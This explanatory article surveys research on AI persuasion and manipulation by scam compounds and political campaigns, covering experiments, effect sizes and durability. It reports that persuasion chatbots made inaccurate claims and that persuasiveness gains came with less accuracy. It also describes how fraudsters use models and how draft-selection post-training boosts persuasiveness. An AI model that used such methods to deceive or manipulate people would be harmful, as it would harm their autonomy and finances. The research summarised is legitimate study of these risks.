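# AI persuasion and manipulation of individuals by fraudsters and political campaigns

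## What is the worry about AI in the hands of con artists and campaigns?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. It mostly involves language models, which are trained on text and can hold a conversation. ChatGPT is the best known. Shops and health services may also use these models to influence people, but con artists and political campaigns cause particular concern. Both have to win over strangers one at a time, and people who do that well are scarce and expensive.

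Many readers first met the worry in a post on X by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On 25 October 2023 he predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" some time before it overtook people in general intelligence, and that strange things might follow. The copy of the post in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* shows 3.7 million views. Altman didn't say who would use this persuasion or who would be harmed by it. Two years later The Decoder, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), declared him right, mainly citing lonely or ill people who came to harm while using companion chatbots that no fraudster or campaign was steering. In October 2025 Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than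 an intentional takeover.

In fraud and campaigning, a person with a motive picks the target and uses AI as a tool. AI systems now out-persuade skilled humans in text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*), though Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges the effects to be much smaller outside the laboratory.

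### A widower and an undecided voter

In romance-baiting, a fraudster builds a friendship or romance with a victim over weeks, then draws them into a fake investment. For example, a retired widower with some savings might answer a friendly text that seems meant for someone else. Over two months the sender becomes the person he talks to most, and then she mentions how well her investments are doing. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of the Southeast Asian compounds that run such schemes. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on making first contact and building trust.

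That figure gives an idea of what it takes to defraud the widower. Someone has to write to him every day for weeks or months, so operators drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They have to write in his language and know facts about him. One survivor said that in the first few conversations, workers had to collect a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. Workers also need practice, so the compounds give them playbooks and weeks of training, including lessons on personality types.

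A language model most obviously reduces the language skill a fraudster needs. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily to translate, polish the tone of messages and draft replies from the chat history. It also reduces the knowledge and practice needed, since the model drafts from everything the victim has written and a new recruit can send what it suggests. Saving workers' time is harder. Some scam compounds were trying to have one worker use a model to answer several victims at once, but insiders reported that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to do the whole job. Senior staff still handled the last stage, in which the victim hands over the money.

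A canvasser can remind a supporter to vote in a minute or two, but changing an undecided voter's mind takes a real conversation. Vice reports that campaigns usually find it cheaper to turn out their existing supporters. Knowing which voters are open to persuasion is also valuable. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, using early field experiments to decide whom to approach gained an organisation 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Experienced canvassers are also expensive. The professional canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour.

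Several firms now sell chatbots to political campaigns. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes how these bots text with thousands of voters at the same time and record what each one cares about. A human usually writes the opening message, and the bot takes over when the voter answers. Tom Carroll, who runs one of these firms, Convos, promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language. The bot saves the campaign time and translation work, and the campaign learns what voters care about from the questions they ask.

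A chatbot does little to get voters to answer in the first place. A partner at another texting firm told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts, which is between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 voters contacted. When Convos texted more than a million Wisconsin voters before a state Supreme Court election, it got a little over 10,000 conversations in just under three weeks, or about one per hundred voters (Deseret News, 2026). In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note that a voter must receive a message before she can accept it. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–$74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for the usual campaign methods. The chatbot is cheaper, though not drastically, and they thought the usual methods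 much easier to scale up.

Most people find it unpleasant to lie to someone for weeks, or to defend a position they think is wrong. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception with language models, points out that a model faces none of the social, emotional or reputational consequences that hold human deceivers back. The review also gives reasons for doubting that AI changes much. Advertisers and propagandists have been refining their methods for a long time, and if both sides of an argument use AI, the effects may cancel out. The second reason applies far better to elections than to fraud, because a fraud victim usually has no one using AI to argue against the scammer.

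### Adviser, practice partner and talker

A persuader can use a language model in three ways, and they leave the target in quite different positions.

As an adviser, the model drafts, translates and criticises, while a human does the talking. The compounds mostly use ChatGPT this way, by copying and pasting. Campaigns can do the same with much less controversy. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional political texting company, told Javaid that he considers it unethical to let generative AI communicate with voters, but he accepts AI for analysing data and guiding volunteers.

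A persuader can prepare by practicing with a model, and the target never sees anything the model wrote. The persuader might argue against the model itself or rehearse on a simulated target, a language model told to answer as a particular person or type of person would. Hackenburg and colleagues built a tool that let elite competitive debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Jones and Bergen mention using models to simulate sections of the population, as a kind of focus group for testing messages.

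A model can converse with the target directly. Some campaigns' bots do this openly and others do not. In fraud, Gressel and colleagues had reports of models sending first messages, but none of a model carrying on the whole courtship.

The difference matters for defence because a notice telling the nurse she is texting with a bot is useless against a human volunteer who rehearsed with one that morning. It also matters for research on misuse. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, covers AI that talks to people and AI text that a human passes on word for word. It leaves out general information on how to be persuasive, which is much of what an adviser provides, and seems to leave out rehearsal too.

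### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in this field, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, including by giving honest reasons they can inspect. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, for instance about who is speaking. Some writers use "persuasion" more strictly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves it for giving reasons that people can examine and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues call that "rational persuasion" and treat manipulation as another form of persuasion.

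*Online Manipulation*, by the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), illustrates the difference between persuasion and deception with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that late shifts would bring more commission because customers shop later on long summer evenings, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff know what she is doing and can refuse. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, but has no power to do so, she deceives them about their options and uses that false belief to steer them.

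People can be manipulated with true information. Susser and colleagues imagine a person who worries about gaining weight and plans an evening of drinking. Friends who know this secretly agree to share articles on social media about the calories in alcohol, and the person sees them and stays sober. The articles are true and the decision is sensible, but Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because the friends hid their influence, and hidden influence is the core of their definition. They see deception as one of several tools of manipulation, along with playing on someone's guilt and framing information misleadingly.

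Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Anne Barnhill holds that a blatant guilt trip is manipulative even though everyone can see it, whereas Susser and colleagues answer that a person who knows what is going on has just given in to a bad reason. El-Sayed and colleagues do not require manipulation to be hidden. They define an AI's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's mind by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the quality of the person's decision. The widower is manipulated under either definition, since his friend does not exist. The dispute matters more for open emotional pressure, such as a campaign message that appeals to a voter's fear.

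Selective truths are harder still to judge. Suppose the nurse asks a campaign's bot about hospitals, and it tells her three true things about the candidate's record but leaves out a vote to close a ward. Checking each statement would not reveal the omission. El-Sayed and colleagues list this kind of cherry-picking among the features that can make an AI's influence harmful. On Susser and colleagues' account, whether it is manipulative seems to depend on what she reasonably assumes. People expect a candidate's leaflet to be one-sided. A bot that invites any question and answers at once looks more like a reference desk, but the Convos bots learn only from the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News. Jones and Bergen think there may be "no bright line" in such cases. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their own distinction is "hard to sustain in practice",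 giving the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

A developer also can't solve the problem by building a model that persuades nobody. A doctor explaining an operation has to choose how to state the risk, and patients react differently to a survival rate than to the equivalent mortality rate. Charities have to persuade people to donate. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, quoted on the University of Birmingham page, gives the example of persuading people to eat better. Persuading a smoker to quit and persuading a pensioner to move his savings into a scam both require paying attention to the person's worries and answering each objection.

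El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm from the outcome of persuasion from harm in the process. Honest reasons can still lead to a bad outcome, as when someone follows good advice about a nutritious meal and serves the meal to a child with an allergy nobody mentioned. Manipulation does harm in the process even if the outcome is good. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that this injury to a person's autonomy goes deeper than any financial loss.

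### How researchers measure persuasion

A randomised experiment is a better test of persuasion than asking people whether a message seems convincing, because, as Chen and colleagues note, such ratings rarely match the message's effect on people's opinions. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards they rated the policy again.

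The people in the unrelated chat are the control group. Researchers need one because people's answers change when they are asked the same question twice, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Random assignment means the groups should differ in age, politics or stubbornness only by chance, so if there is a gap between them at the end, the conversation probably caused it.

Suppose a thousand people rate the statement "Our town should build a tram", and the average is 50. Half of them then talk to an AI that argues for the tram, and the other half chat with an AI about cooking. Afterwards, the tram group averages 58 and the cooking group 51. Because the cooking group's average rose by one point without any persuasion, the effect of the AI's arguments is 58 − 51 = 7 percentage points.

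Another study might use a scale from 1 to 5, on which an effect of 7 is impossible. To compare the two, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. If the standard deviation in the tram study is 28, the effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2, is also 0.25, so the two conversations worked about equally well. Each estimate also has a margin of error due to chance. With 500 people in each group, the tram result has a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5 to 10.5 points. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

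The term "percentage points" can mislead, since researchers use it both for average agreement and for the share of people who agree. Chen and colleagues report both kinds of measure for one experiment. Conversation with a chatbot raised support for benefits for undocumented immigrants by 0.36 on a five-point scale, and the share of people in favour of cheaper state-college fees for them by about 13 percentage points. A seven-point rise in average agreement with the tram does not mean that 7% of people changed sides. Everyone may have become slightly more favourable, or a few people may have changed their minds completely while the rest kept their views. Simon compares a ten-point shift to entering a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

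### Close votes and large losses

Small average effects can still decide an election. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 voters, a candidate losing by 50,500 votes to 49,500 would win if 501 people switched to her. A persuader who changes five votes in every hundred conversations would need about 10,000 conversations, roughly as many as Convos managed in Wisconsin. In an electorate of a million, the same one-point gap would take ten times as many. The campaign group People's Action reported in 2020 that long conversations between human canvassers and voters had moved Donald Trump's vote margin by 3.1%, which it said was more than the winning margin in nine battleground states in 2016. That comparison holds only if canvassers could have such conversations with nearly the whole electorate.

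Fraud is different because it can be profitable even when it fails with almost everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gang contacts 10,000 people and takes $100,000 from each of two of them. An experiment that averaged over all 10,000 would find an effect of practically zero, but the gang would have $200,000. The sums are realistic, since romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Gressel and colleagues. The operators also screen for money and loneliness, so the average participant in a persuasion experiment is a poor guide to what would happen to the widower.

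## How persuasive is a conversation with an AI?

Until about 2025, most experiments found AI roughly as persuasive as ordinary people. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found that artificial communicators, such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, were about as persuasive overall as human ones. Their 2023 article came too early to cover much research on language models.

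Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for papers up to May 2025 that compared language models directly with human persuaders. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, they combined the results of the seven that met their standards, which had 17,422 participants in total, into a single estimate. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

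The seven studies disagreed by much more than chance would explain. Some used GPT-3, from 2020, and others used Claude models from 2024 and 2025. Four of the seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. In one of the conversational studies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Hölbling and colleagues found that the choice of model, the format and the subject together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. But they had only twelve estimates, and several factors can fit twelve numbers well by luck.

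*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive AI messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Research on conspiracy theories gave an early sign of stronger effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued against it. Their belief weakened, and the effect lasted at least two months. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes a later experiment in which AI arguments also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This counts against the explanation that people simply defer to a machine they consider impartial. Language models can also talk people into conspiracy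 theories, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

### Voters in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether conversations with an AI could change how people vote. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump). Each then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates, chosen at random. Afterward, they rated their preference again. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

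This experiment had no control group. Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot with people who had talked to the pro-Harris one, and found a gap of 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). The gap includes the effects of both chatbots, so it isn't directly comparable with an effect measured against an unrelated chat.

Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced much larger gaps. In Canada, with 1,530 participants, the standard version of the conversation produced a 10.0-point gap between the chatbots for Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, with 2,118 participants, the gap between the chatbots for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki was 9.9 points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Waldron he found the effect "shockingly large" for presidential politics.

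Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, though the experiments didn't test this. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts is consistent with this explanation. Just before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues asked 501 people about a state ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most had probably thought about less. Among the 193 without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued for a no vote. People with strong views were compared with a control group. Conversation moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards legalisation and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it, but the figure for opponents is imprecise because there were only 99 of them.

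People who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved most. In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters by 3.9 points when it focused on policy, and the pro-Trump chatbot shifted likely Harris voters by 1.5, according to Waldron. She reports that the larger shift was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

A referee for Nature pointed out, in a published report on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that a committed voter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had switched. The results on voting intentions give a partial answer. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris conversation than after the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the corresponding gaps were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for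 Poilievre. These figures measure stated intentions, and the researchers did not check how anyone voted.

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. In their planned analysis, they estimated that about a third of the immediate change in participants' views remained. The estimate fell to a quarter when they assumed that the 16% who didn't take part again had returned completely to their old views.

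A simpler test compares the two randomly assigned groups again at the follow-up. About 26% of the original gap in candidate preference remained, but the remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers reply that a small effect is hard to detect in a smaller sample. In their simulations, their planned method detected a lasting effect 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the simpler test. But the planned method loses some of the protection of random assignment, because it shows only that people whose answers shifted tended not to shift back. This makes the evidence for a lasting effect weaker than the evidence for an initial one.

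The chatbots made some inaccurate claims despite instructions to stick to facts. In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more of these claims than those for left-leaning ones. Lin and colleagues used another AI model to check the claims. Because that model could be biased, they showed 80 of the American statements, with its verdicts, to about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans. For every statement, the average answer leaned towards agreement with the verdict.

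Real campaigns differ from these experiments in ways that could make the effects larger or smaller. One referee noted that people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that voters normally hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. On the other hand, Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made some of them wary. A bot that hides its purpose would not provoke that wariness.

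### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

The comparison with earlier advertisements is rough because different people saw them in different years. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with an advertisement in the same experiment. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants in total and tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

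In an August 2025 experiment, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for cheaper in-state fees at state colleges. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that argued the same side, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advocate's video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and each of the four models had a larger effect than the video.

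The researchers also planned to test a video advertisement opposing a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault left the screen blank. They instead used a figure from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, which gave 5.9 points for the advertisement compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Only the immigration result comes from a direct, randomised comparison.

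In that comparison, the chatbot also had much more time to persuade people. It wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, perhaps four times as many as a speaker can fit into a one-minute video, so a longer advertisement might have done better.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, this time having them argue against whatever view the participant held. Across both issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share in favour by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error for these combined figures are wide, but Claude had the largest effect and Grok the smallest on both issues. The estimates for the minimum wage alone were more precise, at 16.7 points for Claude and 10.7 for Grok.

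All the models had larger effects when they argued for the more liberal position. This could be because the models argue that side better, or because the conservatives who join online surveys are easier to persuade. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the researchers chose the chatbot's side based on the participant's existing view.

The same research group had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in a similar setting with an older model, Claude 3.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models. If they are right, the rough equality that Hölbling and colleagues found was already out of date when they published it.

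### AI against debaters and canvassers

People can't converse with an advertisement, and most earlier experiments with live human persuaders used ordinary survey participants in that role. To test AI against skilled human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

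The first three experiments were about opinions. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with an AI or a human, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI was one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and was instructed to persuade by providing information.

The researchers looked for strong human opponents for the AI, starting with 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They then held a four-round persuasion tournament on the same site, in which 1,154 people competed over three weeks to change the minds of 2,634 others. 87 of the top performers went on to face the AI.

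The third group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions, and on average they had competed for nearly nine years. The debaters voted on which policy positions they thought they could argue best, and the other groups and the AI then had to argue the same positions. Finally, the researchers hired the 19 professional canvassers, who usually persuade people by speaking rather than typing.

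| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
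| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The table gives each human effect relative to the control group. All the human groups changed people's opinions, and the tournament winners and debaters did considerably better than ordinary people. But the AI had a larger effect than any of them, about 13 points. Even its smallest lead, over the debaters, had a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

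To check whether the average hid a few exceptional individuals, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. None did better than the AI's average, and the best had an effect of 9.9 points. The AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

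In this experiment, the AI's lead over people depended heavily on writing speed. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human speed and length did, a restriction that campaigns and scammers have no reason to impose.

The chat software may also have held the human persuaders back. They couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch. The researchers imposed these rules to stop people from secretly using AI, but they concede that persuaders with prepared answers might work faster. A professional texting operation would have prepared answers, so the gap between it and AI could be smaller than the gap in the experiment.

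Human persuaders might do better in speech than in text. A canvasser can show sympathy in her face and voice, which no one in these experiments could do. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans may do better in person, but they cite research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than written ones, and a study in which careful, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding shows how a language model would compare with a good canvasser at the door.

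Everyone in the experiments was also talking to a stranger, so the AI's lead may not hold against friends, relatives or doctors whom people already trust. This limit matters a great deal for romance-baiting. The widower has been writing to his new friend for two months by the time he hears about an investment. We can't tell from a 14-minute experiment how well an AI would build that kind of trust, or whether it would do so better than a human fraudster.

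### Opinions ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the three opinion experiments for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations (about ten for most people). Of the roughly 4,000 participants, 2,782 replied.

Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders'.

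The follow-up was not preregistered, so the researchers had more freedom in how to analyse it, but they limited that freedom by using the same statistical models as before. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to reply as people who had talked to a human, so the AI's remaining lead doesn't appear to come from a difference in who replied.

The follow-up helps answer a common objection to persuasion experiments, which is that participants may not have changed their minds. Some may guess what the researchers hope to find and give that answer out of politeness, and others may click carelessly. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that neither explanation fits an effect that lasts for months. Someone who was only being polite in October has little reason to give the same answer the following September.

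This is a good argument that the conversations changed some people's minds, but it helps less in estimating the size of the original effect. About 11 of the 12.9 points disappeared, and the follow-up can't show how much of that was real opinion change that faded and how much was only politeness. The AI's lead over human persuaders is probably more reliable than the total effect, because participants didn't know which kind of partner they had and were presumably about equally polite to both.

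Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI kept 14% of its original effect, compared with 5% for human persuaders, though both figures are uncertain. They had considered whether AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, fast messages give people less chance to think of counterarguments, and psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's purpose. A campaign could hold its conversations shortly before polling day, so that more of the effect remained when people voted. A campaign or government that wanted to change public opinion for years would have to keep talking to people. No one yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would tire of them.

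### From opinions to actions

Campaigns and con artists need people to do something, such as vote or send money. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured behaviour directly in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, they had language models try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. To sign, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted with an AI about something else, such as recycling.

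The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. The researchers also reviewed earlier experiments on petitions and found that the conversations often had larger effects than other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, though the earlier experiments varied widely.

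Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and could donate some of it to the organisation. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave an extra 8 pence on average. Participants could also raise more money through the tedious task of clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and even that difference depended on one petition about child poverty. The AI had been arguing for a signature, so these results don't show how much it could have raised by asking for money.

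The petition experiments also raise doubts about how much researchers can learn about behaviour from opinions alone. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested fifteen versions of the conversation, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. The versions that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

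These correlations are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With fifteen data points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the interval around 0.18 is wider still, so the experiments don't rule out a moderate connection. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on the number of signatures, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship hard to see.

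Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signatures. Conversations also mostly changed the opinions of people who had not already supported the petition, but mostly increased signing among those who had. This makes sense because supporters have little room to become more favourable but may not have signed yet.

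Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the US election experiment. The chatbots changed opponents' candidate preferences most, but made supporters about two points more likely to say they would vote. In Canada, the conversations had no clear overall effect on supporters' intention to vote. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss much of what a chatbot might do for a campaign that already has many sympathisers.

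In their last comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues looked at donations. They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to persuade people by text to give to the same charity. This time, the researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, because earlier work suggested this was a good way to get people to act. After about ten minutes of conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

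People who had talked to the canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference of 14.7 pence had a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The AI persuaded a larger share of people to give something, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more.

In this experiment, the AI beat professionals at something close to their own job, and real money was involved. But the sum was tiny, and participants had only just received it from the researchers, whereas AppcoUK's earlier donors had given about £36.50 each on average. Persuading people to give up a few pence of a bonus is much easier than persuading them to give away money they have earned, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI's lead would hold for larger sums. It is even weaker evidence about whether an AI could persuade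 a pensioner to transfer his savings to a stranger's investment scheme.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and offered them the same choice. The effects of the AI and the canvassers were no longer detectable. That would matter to a charity hoping for regular donations, but much less to a fraudster who needs a single large payment.

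## What makes AI persuasive: facts, tailoring or warmth?

The AI that beat debaters and canvassers had instructions to persuade people by giving them information. People who worry about AI persuasion often imagine an AI that uses what it knows about a voter's age, politics and weak spots to tailor its message, or one so friendly that people stop asking questions. Researchers can test the effects of information, tailoring and friendliness by changing one feature of the AI at a time.

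### Facts and evidence

The largest test of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in the journal Science in December 2025. The researchers had 19 language models argue by text with British adults about 707 political positions, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant, and compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

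The abstract's figure of 76,977 participants is the total for three experiments, and many people took part in more than one. Going by their Prolific account numbers, there were 42,357 different people. Software randomly assigned people within each experiment, so repeat participation doesn't invalidate the comparisons, but describing the sample as 77,000 people overstates it by more than 80%.

Conversation itself made AI more persuasive. People who chatted with GPT-4o shifted their views 2.9 points more than people who read a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points.

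Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. The most basic was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 27%. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these methods may still work well when humans use them, because people may doubt that an AI has any empathy.

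Larger gains came from post-training, which is further training of a finished model towards a goal. One method trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, the second model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Imitation made no measurable difference. Choosing among drafts added 2.3 points for two open models, which anyone can download and modify.

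The headline 51% gain from post-training seems to come from the smaller of those open models, a version of Meta's Llama. In the preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) put its effect at about 6 points before post-training and 9 points after, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the second model's choice to matter much. The method would therefore most help groups without the resources to train a leading model. They might make a small model about as persuasive as a leading one, without the safeguards that a large developer may build in.

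Model size also mattered, but less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though as far as the researchers know it was no larger. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which they believe are considerably larger.

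The table sets these gains beside what happened to accuracy, as Hackenburg and colleagues measured it.

| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | −10 to −16 in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Choosing among drafts, open models | 2.3 | −2.2 |
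| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | Larger open models were more accurate |
| Choosing among drafts, leading models | 0.6 | – |
| Personal information about the target | 0.4 | – |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be zero) | +4.9 |

Most of the changes that made AI more persuasive also raised claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness among all the versions they tested.

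### Are the facts true?

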